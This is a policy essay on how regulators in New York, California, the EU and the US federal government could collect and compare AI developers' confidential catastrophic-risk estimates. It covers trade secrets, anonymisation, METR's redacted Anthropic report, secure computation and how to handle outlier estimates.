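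The office is part of the department that supervises New York's banks, so its staff should have colleagues who have dealt with self-interested risk estimates before. But it is very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire in September. Large developers will pay for the office, and its annual reports begin in 2028, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The office might get technical help from a state centre for independent testing of frontier models, whose launch is described in *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (PYMNTS, 2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would add audits by state-licensed auditors, according to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026).

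An Illinois law that takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026) will require audits starting a year later. To compare companies, someone would have to collect findings from several auditors and make sure they had asked the same questions.

The EU's AI Office receives the fullest documents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that American state laws rely heavily on reports that companies publish, whereas the AI Act requires companies to disclose directly to regulators. Under the Code of Practice, a model report contains the company's assessment of the risks and its reasons for accepting them. The Commission can request further information and evaluate a model itself. However, the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Bank supervisors must compare banks' models under Article 78 of the EU's Capital Requirements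 Directive, but neither the Code nor the AI Act requires the AI Office to compare AI companies' judgments.

Of these bodies, the AI Office is best placed to start, because it already has long reports from several companies and can ask questions about them. The American states could catch up by pooling the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. If California's confidentiality rules prevent it from sharing the risk summaries, New York could ask companies for the same summaries directly.

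A federal regulator could collect the material for a comparison in one place, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not created one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the publication Transformer, describes three proposals: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would suit a comparison best, because it would station government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see how each company reached its risk judgment. For now, federal arrangements are voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

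### Four reasons for secrecy

Companies have several reasons to keep risk judgments confidential, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Trade secrets are the most familiar kind of secret. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. A rival could use such details to build a better model, but a regulator doesn't build models, so the remedy is to share them with the regulator and keep them from competitors. Trade secrets also lose value quickly, so a company that would never publish its training methods today might agree to publish them in two years.

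Hazardous technical detail differs from other secrets because anyone who obtains it could use it to cause harm. Suppose a developer reports that its biology filter stops 98% of attacks and attaches the prompts that got through. The regulator needs the 98% figure for its comparison, and a few specialists need to check the prompts, but nobody else should have them. Delaying publication may not help, since instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous after the developer retires the model that wrote them.

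Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. If one developer learns that another's next model is over a threshold and will need months of extra work, it can relax its own schedule or raise its prices. Courts could treat sharing such plans as collusion, even if the companies meant only to improve safety. Cotra notes that companies have tried a private programme for sharing evidence with one another and found it very difficult.

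The usual remedy is for a third party to collect the information and return only old, combined figures. In their 1996 guidelines on health care, American competition authorities said they would not normally challenge a price survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which contributed more than a quarter. They withdrew the guidelines in 2023, so an organiser of an AI exercise should ask for their advice or an explicit exemption. Using a reference model that nobody sells would reduce the problem, because the answers would reveal little about future products.

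The last reason is fear of lawsuits. If a company writes that its model has a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster and the disaster happens, lawyers for the victims will quote the 2%. A company that gave no number would be safer in court. An exemption from public-records requests keeps the summary from journalists, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy.

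A law could bar people who sue an AI developer from using its honest risk estimates as evidence of negligence, but let them use its test results and incident logs. American law makes a similar distinction for plane crashes. People who sue for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause, but they can use facts that its investigators gathered. The protection should not cover estimates that a company knew to be false, because it would then shield companies that deliberately understate risk, which the comparison is meant to detect.

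### Why removing names is not enough

The Basel Committee could publish results for 17 banks without naming them, but leaving out names would not protect the secrets of three AI developers. Suppose A estimates the risk from a reference model at 2%, B at 4% and C at 9%, and the regulator publishes only the average, 5%. A can multiply the average by three and subtract its own estimate to learn that B's and C's add up to 13%. If B has already said in public that it thinks the risk is about 4%, A can work out that C's estimate is about 9%.

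Publishing more statistics reveals more about individual answers. If the regulator also publishes the lowest and highest answers, B learns that the other two developers gave 2% and 9%, and it probably knows its rivals well enough to guess which gave which.

Repeating the exercise can reveal the answer of a company that drops out. Suppose a fourth developer, D, takes part in the first round, and the four answers average 7%, so they add up to 28%. D leaves before the second round, and the remaining three answers average 5%, so they add up to 15%. If the others have not changed their answers, anyone can work out that D's answer was 13%.

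The regulator could add random noise to the average, as statistical offices sometimes do, but this works poorly for small groups. If plausible answers run from 0 to 10%, one company can move an average of three by up to 3.3 percentage points. Noise large enough to hide that would make a published average of 5% nearly useless. In a group of 99, the size of the European credit exercise, one participant could move the average by at most 0.1 points, so the regulator could add much less noise.

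Written explanations are even harder to anonymise, because each developer has its own names for thresholds and its own favourite tests, which a competitor's staff would recognise. When deciding what to publish, a regulator should therefore assume that the companies can identify one another from any detailed material. It could, for example, publish the range of the answers, such as 1% to 10%, and the most common reasons for disagreement.

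### What companies have withheld so far

The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot wanted protections in return for taking part. Each company could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the use of its confidential information. It could also redact that information or have METR present it anonymously. METR mentioned a redaction in the public report only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without saying so.

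The companies had no right to approve the public report and received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. METR has called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose in future assessments.

It is a particular problem for a comparison if developers can withdraw without readers being told. In the example with four developers, suppose D sees that its answer is likely to be the highest and leaves before publication. Readers would see an average of 5% instead of 7% and would not know that a fourth company had taken part. An optimistic company could also leave to avoid questions about an unusually low answer. A regulator could let companies withdraw from a voluntary exercise, but it should publish how many started and how many finished.

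In the autumn, METR got much more access to one company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

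Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence deserves some weight. If the evidence would help competitors build powerful models sooner, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But keeping it secret also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration mattered more.

What a company withholds can also change how its verdict looks. Anthropic's public report in August said the speed-up was less than a factor of two, its early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with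 all this, but it would also have been consistent with an estimate of 1.3, so a regulator with only public reports could not have told whether a company was near its threshold or far below it.

The House of Commons business and trade committee had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on AI security in October. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter on Parliament's website, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

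Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in private. This is right for trade secrets, if the committee can keep them secret. A regulator that runs a comparison should have a legal right to the evidence, so that it does not have to negotiate for it by letter after the verdict is public.

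In California, AI companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the original text for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) contains the same rule for New York. If a later law gave a regulator access to the originals, the regulator could compare what companies published in 2026 with what they had written privately.

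### Four ways to protect the answers

| Arrangement | What it protects well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator sees names and publishes combined results | Trade secrets, and answers that competition law keeps rivals from exchanging | One break-in could expose every company |
| A panel of cleared experts reads the files | Hazardous detail | Few experts have both the knowledge and no ties to a developer |
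| Assessors work at each company | Records that are too sensitive to copy | Different teams may apply different standards |
| Secure computation | Each company's answer, even from the regulator | Nobody can check the answers or ask about them |

Bank supervisors use the first arrangement, the only one in the table that gives a single official both the answers and the authority to act on them. Its weakness is that it concentrates secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near misses. A regulator with files from five developers would be an even more attractive target than METR.

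The central office can reduce the risk of exposing companies' secrets by holding less information. It needs each company's judgments, the assumptions behind them and a list of the evidence, but the evidence itself can stay at the company, where assessors read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too secret to share directly. That might work for training data, but a summary by the company's own model would be a poor way to investigate whether that model is dangerous.

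On-site work supports a comparison only if the assessors use the same standard at every company. The regulator could send one team to all five companies, or have two members of each team move on to the next company. Assessors who move between companies will know secrets from each, so they should have to wait before taking a job at a competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend such cooling-off periods, along with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation.

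Cleared experts are most useful for the small part of the evidence that is dangerous in itself. For example, three biologists could read the successful attacks on each company's filter and rate, on a common scale, how much the attacks would have helped a novice. The regulator would get the ratings without having to hold the prompts.

Secure computation protects secrets the most, because the companies can calculate a joint result without showing their answers to anybody. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012), Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed it for financial firms, which also rely on trade secrets. With their methods, firms could calculate totals, correlations and measures of concentration without trusting a third party with the data.

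In a simple version, the three developers again have answers of 2%, 4% and 9%. Each splits its answer into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 7 | −10 | 5 | 2 |
| B's answer | −3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| C's answer | 8 | 12 | −11 | 9 |
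| Total of the parts held | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

Each company announces only the total in its own column. The three totals add up to 15, so the average is 5%. A has seen one part of B's answer and one part of C's, but it can't learn anything about either answer from that part alone if the companies draw the parts at random from a large enough range of numbers.

The method hides the inputs, but a developer can still infer something about them from the result. A can subtract its own 2% from the 15% total and learn that B and C gave 13% together, just as it could if a regulator had published the average. The companies could limit this by choosing a less informative result. For instance, the computation could name any developer whose estimate is less than a tenth of the median, and otherwise report only that there was none.

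A company can also enter a false number, and the computation will not detect it. The regulator cannot read the reasoning behind an estimate, check the test logs or notice that a developer misunderstood the question. In the Basel Committee's trading study, much of the apparent disagreement came from misread instructions, and nobody would have found those mistakes under secure computation. The method is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator with legal powers. It may be more useful where companies have no regulator they all trust, for example if American and Chinese developers wanted to compare estimates without sending them to each other's governments.

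Most of these precautions matter less for a reference case than for a company's own product, because an estimate of the risk from a retired model or an invented deployment plan contains few secrets apart from the techniques the company used to test it. A regulator could start with reference cases under simple confidentiality rules, then add the security it needs before collecting judgments about unreleased models.

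### What to do about an outlier

Suppose five developers assess the same reference model. The median estimate is 10%, and developer A's is 1%. The regulator should first ask A to explain its estimate, without revealing the median or saying that A's answer is low, because A might then simply raise it. The regulator should send the same questions to a developer near the middle and to the one with the highest estimate, so that receiving them does not identify A as the outlier. It could ask how many attempts each developer assumed an attacker would get, which safeguards it assumed were in place, and which piece of evidence lowered its estimate most.

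A may have misread the question, for example by assuming that the attacker gives up after one failure. It should then submit a corrected answer, and the regulator should keep both versions. Or A may know something its peers do not, for example from running a trial in which nearly all the volunteers failed at the same laboratory step. The regulator should then check the trial and share the result with the other developers without naming A, so that they can revise their estimates.

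If the explanation is weak, assessors should visit the company to read its test plan, logs and drafts. They should also find out whether A used the same reasoning for its own product, since an error about a reference model harms nobody by itself. Bank supervisors usually have time for such an investigation, but an AI developer may release its next model within weeks, so the regulator needs temporary measures, such as limiting the new model to vetted users until the company has answered.

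When the investigation does not settle who is right, the regulator could require A to act as if its product had crossed the relevant threshold until A produces better evidence. A could keep its method and its opinion, but it would have a reason to run the missing test.

Penalties should be for deception. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under this rule, a low estimate alone would not justify a fine, but one might be justified if records showed that A's testers had found 10% and that managers changed it to 1% without a technical reason. SB 53 does not let the state delay a release, so California could punish such a company only after the model was in use.

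The regulator should also respond quickly to an unusually high estimate. If the developer that gave 40% has found a way around a filter that its rivals also use, the regulator should warn those rivals the same day, and can do so without naming the developer.
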